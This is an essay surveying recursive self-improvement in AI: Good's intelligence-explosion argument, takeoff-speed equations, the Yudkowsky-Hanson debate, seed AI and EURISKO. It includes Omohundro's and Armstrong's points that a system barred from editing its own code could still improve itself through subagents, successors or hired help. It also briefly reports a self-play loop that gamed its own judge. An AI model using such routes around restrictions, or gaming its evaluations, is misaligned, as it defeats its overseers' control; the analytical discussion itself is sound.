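# Recursive self-improvement as a route to general intelligence: explicit self-modification or hill-climbing

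## Two routes to a self-improving machine, and how to tell them apart

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which gains in ability help produce further gains. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually comes with a forecast that once machines are good enough at designing machines, each generation will build a better one, and ability will rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers on the subject call this rise a takeoff and argue about whether it would be fast or slow. They also disagree about whether the machine has to understand its own workings and rewrite them on purpose, or whether trial and selection can produce general intelligence without any understanding, as biological evolution did in humans.

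### Good's argument

The best-known form of the forecast comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
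4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument has a gap between the third step and the fourth. A machine that designs better than any human may not design something better than itself, and a series of ever smaller improvements is not an explosion. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis". It states that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Much depends on this premise. If every generation builds a successor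 20% more able than itself, ten generations multiply ability by about six. But if the gain halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, ability never reaches one and a half times its starting level.

Software that improves itself can run out of improvements to make. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gave the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Its user then runs it on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the next 3%, and after a few more passes it stops getting faster.

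Good did not specify how the better machine comes to exist. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Of the later ones, which machines would design, he wrote: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" As Yampolskiy recounts, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1966 of a machine that improves "both itself and its model of itself", which makes self-understanding part of the process. John von Neumann, in work published the same year, described only a critical level of complexity above which automata can produce other automata more complex than themselves, and he did not require the automata to understand what they are doing.

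### Hill-climbing

An optimiser is any process that searches for things that score high on some measure. Hill-climbing is a very simple one: make a small change, keep it if the score goes up, discard it if not, and repeat. Suppose a game-playing program has one adjustable setting, with whole-number values from 0 to 10, and that its score in test matches depends on the setting like this:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
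|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 11 |

A hill-climber that starts at setting 1 and tries the values on either side will move to 2 and then to 3, where the score is 9. It stops there because both neighbours score lower. Setting 3 is a local peak, the best point in its neighbourhood, but setting 9 scores 15. The climber can't reach setting 9 because it would have to pass through a score of 3, and it never moves to a lower score. If it had started at setting 6, it would have climbed straight to 15.

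Two standard ways around this are to start the search from many places at once and to try a large jump now and then. From setting 3, a jump of five lands on 8, where the score is 12, and the climb resumes. Both methods rely only on the score, not on any knowledge of why some settings work better than others.

Hill-climbing, in its broad sense, covers many methods. Evolution makes random changes to a population and lets the better-scoring variants reproduce. Program search varies pieces of code. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's numerical weights slightly would reduce the error, then adjusts them all together. It uses far more information about the local slope than random mutation does, but it too works without any account of what the weights are for.

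### Explicit self-modification

Suppose the setting in the same program is the number of past positions it keeps in memory. The score dips at middle settings because the table of positions outgrows the computer's fast memory, then recovers at higher settings as the benefit of the extra positions begins to outweigh the delay. A program that could read its own code and model how it runs could find the cause of the dip. It could then go directly to setting 9, or rewrite the way it stores positions so that the dip disappears. The hill-climber could not make that rewrite, because it can only adjust one number.

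In explicit self-modification, a system deliberately changes its own code or weights, using some representation of how it works. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2007 definition of self-improving AI as a system that "understands its own behavior" and can change itself in order to improve. The same idea lies behind the seed AI, a small first system designed to reach general intelligence mainly by redesigning itself.

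The two routes differ in how the system finds changes to itself, so altering its own code does not by itself put a program on the explicit self-modification route. Some computer viruses, as Yampolskiy notes, constantly rewrite themselves to escape detection, but they become no better at anything. A program that makes random edits to its own source code and keeps the versions that score higher is hill-climbing.

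In 2015 Yampolskiy described obstacles to both routes. He classed evolutionary algorithms as a weak form of self-improvement, in which easy early gains give way to diminishing returns and the underlying algorithm is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable. An exhaustive search through all programs up to some length would find a better one if one existed, but no computer could complete the search. He also considered a system with enough scientific competence to engineer its own replacement. He said the field's fundamental open problem was whether any system can intentionally invent something more capable than itself. He knew of no working software that improved itself recursively by either route.

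### Successors and copies

Many systems fit neither description cleanly, partly because the method of finding a change is independent of what changes. A system can modify itself or build another system.

| | The system changes itself | The system builds or trains another |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and selection finds the change | A program tests random edits to its own code and keeps the ones that score higher | A breeding program produces new controllers and keeps the best |
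| Understanding finds the change | A program reads its own code, diagnoses a fault and repairs it | An AI engineer works out a better design and builds it |

Real projects also mix the two routes. An AI system might propose a change for good reasons, then accept or reject it based on a benchmark score. It might also deliberately choose to train a copy of itself on new data, but the improvement would then come from gradient descent, which involves no understanding. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, describes a possible future stage called "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train models themselves and Claude, Anthropic's model, continuously improves later versions of Claude. Such a loop would involve a lot of both deliberate engineering and hill-climbing.

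The right-hand column matters for safety as well as classification. Omohundro argued that trying to prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own code, or by giving it an aversion to editing itself, only gives the system another problem to solve. A system that will not touch its machine code could still build improved versions of itself as separate systems, put new algorithms into external "assistants" and consult them, hire an outside party to do the work, or add a programmable layer on top of its existing code.

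Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the general point in 2015 that a system can self-improve without self-modifying. The easiest way is to create a subagent and give it the system's own resources and abilities. The system could also leave itself unchanged and reshape the process around it. For instance, a system that can't experiment on people might give advice that leads to more natural experiments.

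It seems that a system that doesn't understand its own design would find it harder, but not impossible, to build a capable successor. People can't rewrite their own brains and don't fully understand them, yet they are building AI. Whether a system would want to improve itself is a separate dispute. Omohundro thought that any rational system would, whereas the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the incentives are more complicated. His objection is about motive, so it doesn't affect Armstrong's point about what a system could do.

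### Two uses of one term

"Recursive self-improvement" now has a narrow use and a broad one, and people often carry conclusions from one to the other without noticing.

In the narrow sense, recursive self-improvement means an AI rewriting the cognitive algorithm it runs on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea, described it in 2008 as "rewriting your own source code in RAM", the computer's working memory, while the program runs. LessWrong's reference entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. It expresses doubt that systems not built for this, including neural networks, could do it easily.

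In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is any process in which the abilities of AI models help improve AI models. An AI that writes training code for its developer takes part in this process even without any understanding of how its own weights produce its behaviour. It curates data, tunes settings and runs experiments much as a human researcher would.

A system that can see how it works and edit itself directly gets feedback quickly, and it might understand how its goals are encoded well enough to preserve them through the edit. An AI researcher working on an opaque successor gets slower feedback and has to find out by experiment whether the successor has the intended goals, as human developers already do. So an argument for a very fast takeoff that assumes self-transparency needs further support before it applies to automated research. The two routes may become harder to tell apart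 over time if interpretability research (the study of how neural networks work) lets AI systems inspect and adjust their own internals.

In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that everyone agrees "recursive self-improvement" refers to feedback from model capabilities to model improvements. But some people apply the term to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous growth. The researchers chose to avoid it as a technical term and to ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". According to Cunningham, Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishes two versions. In the "maximalist" version, an AI designs its own successor autonomously, and in the "prosaic" version, productivity gains at AI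 laboratories compound.

The broad sense is more useful for comparing cases because it leaves open who or what makes the changes. The narrow sense would exclude blind search by definition, however much improvement it produced.

### Three questions for any case

Candidates for a self-improving process range from an early-1980s program that edited its own rules to the AI laboratories of 2026. Three questions help to classify each one.

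The question is whether the process improved its own ability to improve, because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on that step. A process that only improves its product may be powerful without leading to an explosion.

One test is whether the process produced behaviour its designers did not foresee. Such surprises are evidence that it can find things beyond their understanding. A blind search that only returns what its designers already had in mind does little more than save them labour.

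A system has general intelligence to the extent that it can model unfamiliar surroundings and pursue goals in them. If search finds the machinery for this more easily than programmers can write the right behaviour for each case, hill-climbing may naturally lead to general intelligence.

A process might surprise its makers and produce general abilities even though its method of improvement never changes.

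### Why a rising score does not show a better improver

The first question is the hardest to answer from published results, because most projects report a rising score, which can have several causes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examine these causes in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They use "improver" for the part of a loop that proposes changes, as distinct from the part that changes.

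A loop's score can rise through luck alone. Suppose a loop scores a starting system and then 99 proposed changes, none of which makes any real difference. Each score contains independent random noise, and the loop accepts a proposal whenever it beats the current best. The second score has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on, so the expected number of accepted "improvements" is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 4.2. If the noise is Gaussian, the final score will on average exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, that is an apparent gain of five points with no real improvement. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which uses tasks that played no part in choosing which changes to keep.

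A held-out test can still mislead if its grader shares the biases of the judge inside the loop. Suppose the judge overrates long answers and the model learns to write them. A second grader with half that bias will count half of the spurious gain as real. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy on a hidden check stayed flat. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

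Even with perfect measurements, an improver can look better than it is, as a small example of theirs shows. Two states of a system, A and B, both score zero, but any improver can expect to gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. (A might be a program near the limit of its design, and B a program with one bad bug.) A run starts in state A, where the first improver gains 0.1, and later reaches state B, where a newer improver gains 0.8. The newer improver looks eight times as good as the first, although it is no better.

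| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

The run fills in only the two cells on the diagonal, where each improver is paired with its own state. Suppose instead that the earlier improver gains 0.1 from either state and the later one gains 0.8 from either state. The later improver would then be much better, but the run would produce the same two numbers. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases when the system's state determines its improver, because each state is then paired with only one improver. The opposite error is also possible, because gains may shrink as a system nears its ceiling even while the improver gets steadily better.

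The swap test runs an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system on the same budget, then compares the successors they produce on tasks that neither used for selection. If the later improver gains 0.1 when started from state A, the apparent progress came from the state; if it gains 0.8, the improver has got better. The test is simplest when the improver is a separate module. If a system improves itself with the same code it uses for everything else, an experimenter could give both versions a copy of the older one to improve.

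A related experiment compares a full run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. This measures whether letting the improver change helps overall. But the two runs soon reach different states, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that the later improver does better than the earlier one when both start from the same state.

Chen and colleagues separate five claims that papers on self-improvement make, each of which needs its own evidence.

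| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | A held-out test with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets |
| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | The same held-out test at every retained round |
| Repeatability | The loop works again when someone reruns it | At least two full, independent reruns, with the variation between them |
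| Better improver | The later improver produces better successors than the earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with total cost |

The claims cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A loop can produce a better system every time someone runs it without improving at every round, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one in a run whose scores do not improve. If drawing many answers from the original system and keeping the best would have produced the same gain with the same amount of computation, the loop has added nothing beyond extra search. A census of published studies, by the same authors, found that researchers rarely run the swap test.

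An improver that never changes can satisfy the first three claims. A fixed learning rule, meaning a training procedure that stays the same throughout, may turn a network of random weights into a champion, round after round, and do it again on the next run. Good's explosion also needs the fourth claim to hold generation after generation, without the gains dying away.

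## Yudkowsky's seed AI proposal and the dispute over it

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed the fullest plan for a machine that improves itself by understanding itself. Yudkowsky (2007) set it out in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter he wrote in 2002 while working at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

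### What a seed AI would contain

The design has five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems such as vision that turn raw input into features), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level above code is built from the one below it. Yudkowsky expected programmers to have some success writing sensory systems directly, but he didn't think they could produce general intelligence by writing a separate module for each kind of problem, however many they wrote.

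To work on itself, a seed AI also needs a sensory modality for code and a working model of itself. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters who place one pixel at a time, because our ancestors never needed to perceive programs. An AI with built-in perception of code might beat people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence. With a model of itself, it should notice which rules of thumb it is using, learn what results they tend to bring, and give more computing time to those that help.

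In his 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky added an example. If an AI writes a chess program, the program is separate from the AI, but if it designs a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can install the result in itself and may then do better on the next problem. It may be unclear whether a new method is better, since it might store memories faster but recall them less accurately. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI would know what its memory contributes to its other processes and how much that contribution matters to its goals. Without that insight, he said, human programmers would probably do most of the improving.

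In the 2007 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would bring no benefit until the system had some general intelligence, which people would have to build first. He expected recursive self-improvement to follow from a working seed AI, and warned against treating it as a shortcut to intelligence. But later summaries tend to leave out the need to build some general intelligence first. LessWrong's entry *Seed AI* describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and reaches the human level or beyond by rewriting its own source code.

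The chapter rates an AI's progress on several scales, which need not move together. Here are two of them:

| Stage | What the AI understands about code | What its self-improvement can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can rewrite code without changing the underlying method, as an optimising compiler does to speed up a program | It runs through a fixed set of routines and stops |
| 2 | It can recognise that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose | It finds more improvements by searching, but at exponentially rising cost |
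| 3 | It can connect a measure such as speed of recall to the method responsible | It always has small improvements to make, but only its programmers open up new kinds |
| 4 | It can trace its idea of intelligence through its own thinking and down to its source code | It sometimes improves itself enough to bring new kinds of improvement within reach |

Even the fourth stage is not an explosion, which would require the improvements available at each level to be enough for the AI to reach the next level without human help.

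Yudkowsky argues that understanding has an advantage over blind search when changes only work together. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. In principle, evolution could make new proteins possible by giving a redundant word a new meaning. But this would garble existing proteins throughout the organism unless millions of other mutations replaced that word everywhere at the same time, and evolution can't coordinate those mutations. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes when they rename a function, by updating every line that uses the old name.

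Yudkowsky allowed that blind search from an unintelligent core might in theory produce a generally intelligent machine, since evolution had produced general intelligence without foresight. He found this possibility disturbing because he could think of no way to give such a system a human moral outlook. He therefore preferred explicit self-modification partly for safety reasons.

Yudkowsky later gave up on the blueprint. On his website he called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, and said he no longer thought the chapter's theory was useful for building an AI from scratch. But he still thought self-improvement could be explosive.

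### The 2008 argument

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AI was likely at some point to "go FOOM", meaning that one system would become vastly more capable than anything else around in weeks or hours, not years or decades. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, one of his posts, separates the things an optimiser improves from the machinery that does the improving. The argument runs roughly as follows:

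1. Natural selection improves organisms, but organisms rarely improve natural selection. The few exceptions, such as cells and sexual recombination, mark new eras in the history of life.
2. Human brains improve science and technology, but science and technology have not redesigned the brain. Writing and the scientific method help people think, but the organ they think with is the same as it was when farming began.
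3. Both processes still delivered results at a steady or rising pace, with an improver that hardly changed.
4. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no fixed improver. Any gain in its design could make it a better designer.
5. Feeding output back into input changes the shape of growth. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $100 over ten years if its owner spends the interest. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the income itself grows.
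6. A weak AI would make the few improvements within its reach and then stop. A strong enough AI would make improvements that lead to further improvements, and its progress would be extremely fast.

Yudkowsky thought anything between these two outcomes was very unlikely. For an AI to improve at a pace people could follow, its returns from self-improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole". His examples of the weaker outcome were an optimising compiler, which can speed itself up only once, and EURISKO, a program that improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress.

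The third step is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky used it to answer people who suspected that each equal gain in intelligence would need exponentially more rewriting. He replied that natural selection had produced humans under roughly constant pressure, and that the later steps had not taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. But this is evidence about how hard it was for evolution to improve brains up to the human level, not about how hard it would be for a designer at that level to go further. Yudkowsky acknowledged that insightful design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, but he thought this unlikely. He also described his reasoning as analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions.

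Critics at the time pointed to computer chips as a counterexample. Chipmakers had kept up their regular doublings only by spending exponentially more money, and an AI that kept researching only its own design might face the same problem. Yudkowsky thought the historical record nearly ruled out returns that diminished fast enough to matter. He asked what other obstacle could hold the AI back that it couldn't remove.

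### What a simple equation adds

A simple growth equation shows how much the argument depends on the rate of return:

dI/dt = c · I^k

This is a teaching model, not a forecast. I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is its growth rate, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent k determines how much a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. If intelligence doubles, it grows about 1.4 times as fast when k is 0.5, twice as fast when k is 1, and about 2.8 times as fast when k is 1.5.

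Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 0.1. The solutions are (1 + 0.05t)² for k = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for k = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for k = 1.5.

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | unbounded |

The three curves are hard to tell apart at first, but by time 20 one has reached 4, another has reached about 7.4, and the third has diverged to infinity.

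Growth in the first column neither fizzles nor explodes. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, but growth continues, and I reaches 36 by time 100. Any k between 0 and 1 gives the same kind of growth, so in this model a wide range of k values lies between a fizzle and an explosion. A k above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. If c were 0.01, the third column would take 200 time units to blow up instead of 20. If the unit is a month, that is almost seventeen years instead of less than two.

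Whether self-improvement fizzles or explodes therefore depends on k, and how soon depends on c, but the 2008 argument doesn't establish either number. The history in its first two steps is of improvers that barely changed, so it is poor evidence about what happens when the improver does change. The value of k also depends on how we measure intelligence. If we measure the machine in the k = 1 column by the logarithm of I, exponential growth becomes a straight line and k becomes 0, although the machine's history is the same.

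Growth stops altogether only if the equation includes something extra, such as a ceiling. The post *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a program that is already 25% as efficient as possible. Its author can double its efficiency only twice, and any further gains have to come from hardware or from doing a different task.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite time, for example when the rate of progress is proportional to I multiplied by its logarithm. Ord also draws attention to the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. If successive generations take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, and so on, halving each time, an unlimited number of them would fit into 16 months. But if no system can design, train and test a successor in less than a month,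 the halving stops there and growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, though progress could still be very fast.

Yudkowsky distrusted equations of this kind. His 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* argues that no mathematics could predict the path quantitatively, because real progress would include sudden insights and bottlenecks. He preferred to compare self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. *Why AI may not foom* explains that a reactor's behavior depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9 more, one improvement leads to a total of ten and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the total has no limit. Writers usually call this number k as well, but it isn't the exponent in the equation above.

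A chain reaction has the sharp threshold that the fizzle-or-explode claim needs. But for self-improvement, the threshold is only sharp if the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to stays constant. That number might fall from 1.1 to 0.9 once an AI has used up its easiest improvements, or rise from 0.9 to 1.1 after a conceptual breakthrough.

### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky's main opponent in 2008 was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson agreed that tools help people make better tools, and that this sometimes leads to bursts of growth. But he doubted that one small project could grow that way on its own and leave the rest of the world behind.

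Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which seeks money to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and sustained enough to substantially change the world's economic growth rate.

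The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never expected to take over the world, but if rapid self-improvement by a small team were possible, his team had an unusually good chance of achieving it. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

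Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. He thought much the same about minds, expecting a large stock of useful knowledge to matter more than a clever architecture. This is partly why he was fond of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

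If Hanson is right, a project that works alone gives up most of its sources of improvement. If 95% of a team's progress depends on ideas and components from elsewhere and 5% on the quality of its own tools, doubling the quality of those tools speeds up its progress by only 5%. Ideas also leak to other projects. Hanson pointed out that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information spreading more easily, and he expected that trend to continue.

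Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important component. Better software could help the engineers, but it couldn't redesign their brains. An AI could improve the system that was making the improvements. He thought Hanson overlooked how much brains contribute because their work is invisible. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not make them scientists, and he thought stored knowledge was equally useless without the right algorithms to use it. Hanson wasn't persuaded that AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. He said growth had opened new channels for growth before, so the issue was how closely self-improving AI resembled those earlier cases.

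Engelbart's story shows that a self-improvement loop can be weak if it covers only a small part of the work, but it is much poorer evidence about a loop that covers all of it. The chimpanzee comparison shows that brain design matters a lot, but not that a mind could find a better design quickly. Hanson also assumes that only a large community can supply thousands of small insights. A single project running a great many copies of a capable AI might supply them itself, provided the copies didn't all miss the same things.

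### Opaque weights

Yudkowsky designed the seed AI around code that it could read. Today's strongest AI systems store most of what they have learned in numerical weights, which come from gradient descent and don't resemble a well-organised program. By 2023 critics were arguing that such systems could not improve themselves in the way he had described.

A program might find a slow routine in its own source code and replace it, but a neural network inspecting its own weights would find billions of unlabelled numbers, many of which may be involved in several behaviours at once. Checking that an edit had left the network's goals intact might be as complicated as the network itself. The network could train a successor instead, but training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so each round of self-improvement would be expensive. On this view, anyone who expected an intelligence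 explosion because they expected a seed AI should now consider an explosion less likely.

The best reply is that weights are like compiled code, the machine-readable version of a program that people rarely edit directly. The real source code of a neural network is its architecture, training program and data, which are far easier to read and which an AI can work on. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in *Hard Takeoff*, which treats building a new AI and self-improvement as "pretty much the same thing" for an AI. The critics answered that better training code would not bring very large gains, which can only be settled by trying.

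Some people replied, more boldly, that AI might learn to predict the effects of editing a network's weights, much as it learned to predict how proteins fold. But finding a helpful edit requires information about the network's mistakes, and gradient descent already extracts that information efficiently.

An AI could also improve itself by building tools instead of changing its weights. People are very bad at 3SAT, a puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. So they wrote programs that solve these puzzles far faster than any person, even though the puzzles are probably exponentially hard in the worst case. A model that writes tools for itself becomes more capable in a similar way, without knowing how its weights work.

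Another suggestion requires almost no self-understanding. A model proposes new AI designs, an automatic system trains and scores them on a wide range of tasks, and the results guide the next proposals. This is hill-climbing with an intelligent source of proposals. Its proponent estimated that the search would need several thousand candidates costing at least $2 million each, or several billion dollars in total, and took this as a reason not to expect a sudden explosion.

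Most of these replies defend recursive self-improvement by giving up the seed AI. They don't settle how large the gains would be. In 2022, a researcher writing as Beren had tried to estimate this from the machine learning of the time. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* uses the chain-reaction model and looks for evidence of whether each gain leads to more or less than one further gain.

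The strongest evidence came from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as developers use more data and computing power. The returns diminish steeply. If error were proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for example, halving it would take about a million times as much computing power. Beren concluded that scaling up existing models was unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff by itself. A sudden change just above the human level also seemed unlikely, since the curves had kept the same shape over many orders of magnitude.

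I think this evidence is narrower than it first appears, because a scaling law describes what more computing power achieves under a given training method, whereas a self-improving AI would also try to change the method. Beren named other uncertainties, including how much a lower error would help a model obtain more computing power, and whether scaling might carry a model past a threshold that allows stronger self-improvement.

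In 2022 there was less evidence elsewhere. Researchers had begun to train language models on their own best outputs, but Beren knew of no measurements over repeated rounds, and guessed with 65% confidence that the gains would shrink. Attempts to automate the design of networks and training methods had produced nothing in widespread use. By 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* listed AI-written code for new AI systems among several minor examples of partly automated AI research.

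### What had the argument claimed?

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger argued that MIRI had not been wrong about recursive self-improvement, even if seed AI looked less likely after deep learning. They wrote that the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not "expect seed AI". MIRI had spent so much time on the point because, around 2008, many people thought that AI could not go far beyond human ability, or that economic growth would carry on as usual if it did.

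They conceded that seed AI had probably been Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off, and that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. They also accepted that people might "fumble their way" to a general AI with dangerous abilities before it did much self-improvement. But they counted the game-playing program AlphaZero in their favour, because it had surpassed human players without needing anything as exotic as self-improvement.

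Their version of the argument is easier to defend because they claim less. Their conclusion could still be true if an AI took a decade to far surpass humans and many companies shared the gains. In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted a local jump within weeks or hours, largely because an AI could rewrite its own algorithms. AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass human ability in a narrow field very quickly. But its training procedure stayed the same, so it is not evidence for an explosion in which the improver keeps getting better.

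By then, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the gradualist side from Hanson. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced. Gradualists argue that AI research is one human activity among many, and that AI will probably become good at it around the same time as other skilled work. Progress would then accelerate over years, without a special threshold at which self-improvement takes off. AI systems that write code seemed to fit this view, since they learned to program from human examples and use much the same methods as people, with nothing like the special perception of code that Yudkowsky had imagined.

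MIRI's side still expected sudden jumps, arguing that humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees had not and that a machine might cross a similar one without rewriting itself. But in the discussion that followed the essay, its defenders acknowledged that they and Yudkowsky might have confused the threshold for self-improvement with other such thresholds. If so, the case for sudden jumps depends more on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees than on the feedback loop.

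A published reply to Soares and Bensinger argued that seed AI could not have been just a way of making a point about the limits of intelligence, because the Singularity Institute had meant to build one. It cited the institute's website from around 2006 and a 2011 debate with Hanson in which Yudkowsky jokingly called his employer the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

Other records support the reply. Yudkowsky announced the draft of his chapter in a notice preserved as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*. He presented the chapter as the institute's "shot at the problem" of a general theory of intelligence, including a discussion of seed AI. The revision history of LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry includes a note that the page needs updating because it still describes the institute as trying to build a seed AI.

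## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a weak self-improving system would make a few gains and then stop, and he cited EURISKO as one example. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived the program in 1976 and developed it over the next six years. It could edit the rules that guided its own search, and it helped Lenat win a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982.

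### From AM to EURISKO

Lenat's *AM* (1976) presented EURISKO's predecessor, a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics, starting from simple ideas about sets. The program used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose what to try next and judge the results. Lenat later called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982).

AM stored each concept's definition as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering that code. For example, a program can test whether two sets are equal by taking an item from the first set, checking that the second set also contains it, removing it from both, and repeating until both are empty. AM deleted the check, so the remaining code removed one item from each set at a time and returned "true" if both sets ran out together, which tested whether they were the same size. According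 to *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), this edit led AM to the concept of the number of items in a set.

AM slowed down as its concepts got further from the ones it started with. It found unique factorisation (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way) and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but it could not predict that the first would matter more. Its heuristics never changed, whereas people who work in a new field develop rules of thumb that suit it. Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as it explored other concepts.

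### Heuristics that edit heuristics

EURISKO stored each thing it worked on in a data structure called a unit. The journalist George Johnson, in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, compares a unit to a box containing slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a wargame, had slots for the gun's categories, its firing range and its Worth, a score from 0 to 1000. The gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 because the simulated ships carrying it kept losing.

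EURISKO stored heuristics as units with Worth scores, just as it stored weapons and mathematical functions, so it could edit them in the same way. It kept a list of tasks, called an agenda, for each topic and ranked the tasks by the reasons for doing them. It chose a topic, took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics, and recorded how long they took and what they produced.

Lenat, in *EURISKO*, a companion paper from 1983, follows a heuristic called H12 through a full cycle:

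1. H12 had a long record of use. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operator that had often succeeded, so EURISKO put "generalise H12" on an agenda.
2. When EURISKO reached the task, a further heuristic picked out the word AND in H12's quick test of whether it might be relevant. It replaced AND with OR to make a new version, H12'.
3. H12' passed the quick test much more often than H12, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often.
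4. EURISKO deleted H12' and generated several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the "if" part of a heuristic. Another prohibited generalising the slot that held the quick test, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot.
5. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each one only some chance of being followed and tracked its results. The rule about AND and OR survived permanently, as did a variant of the rule about the quick test.

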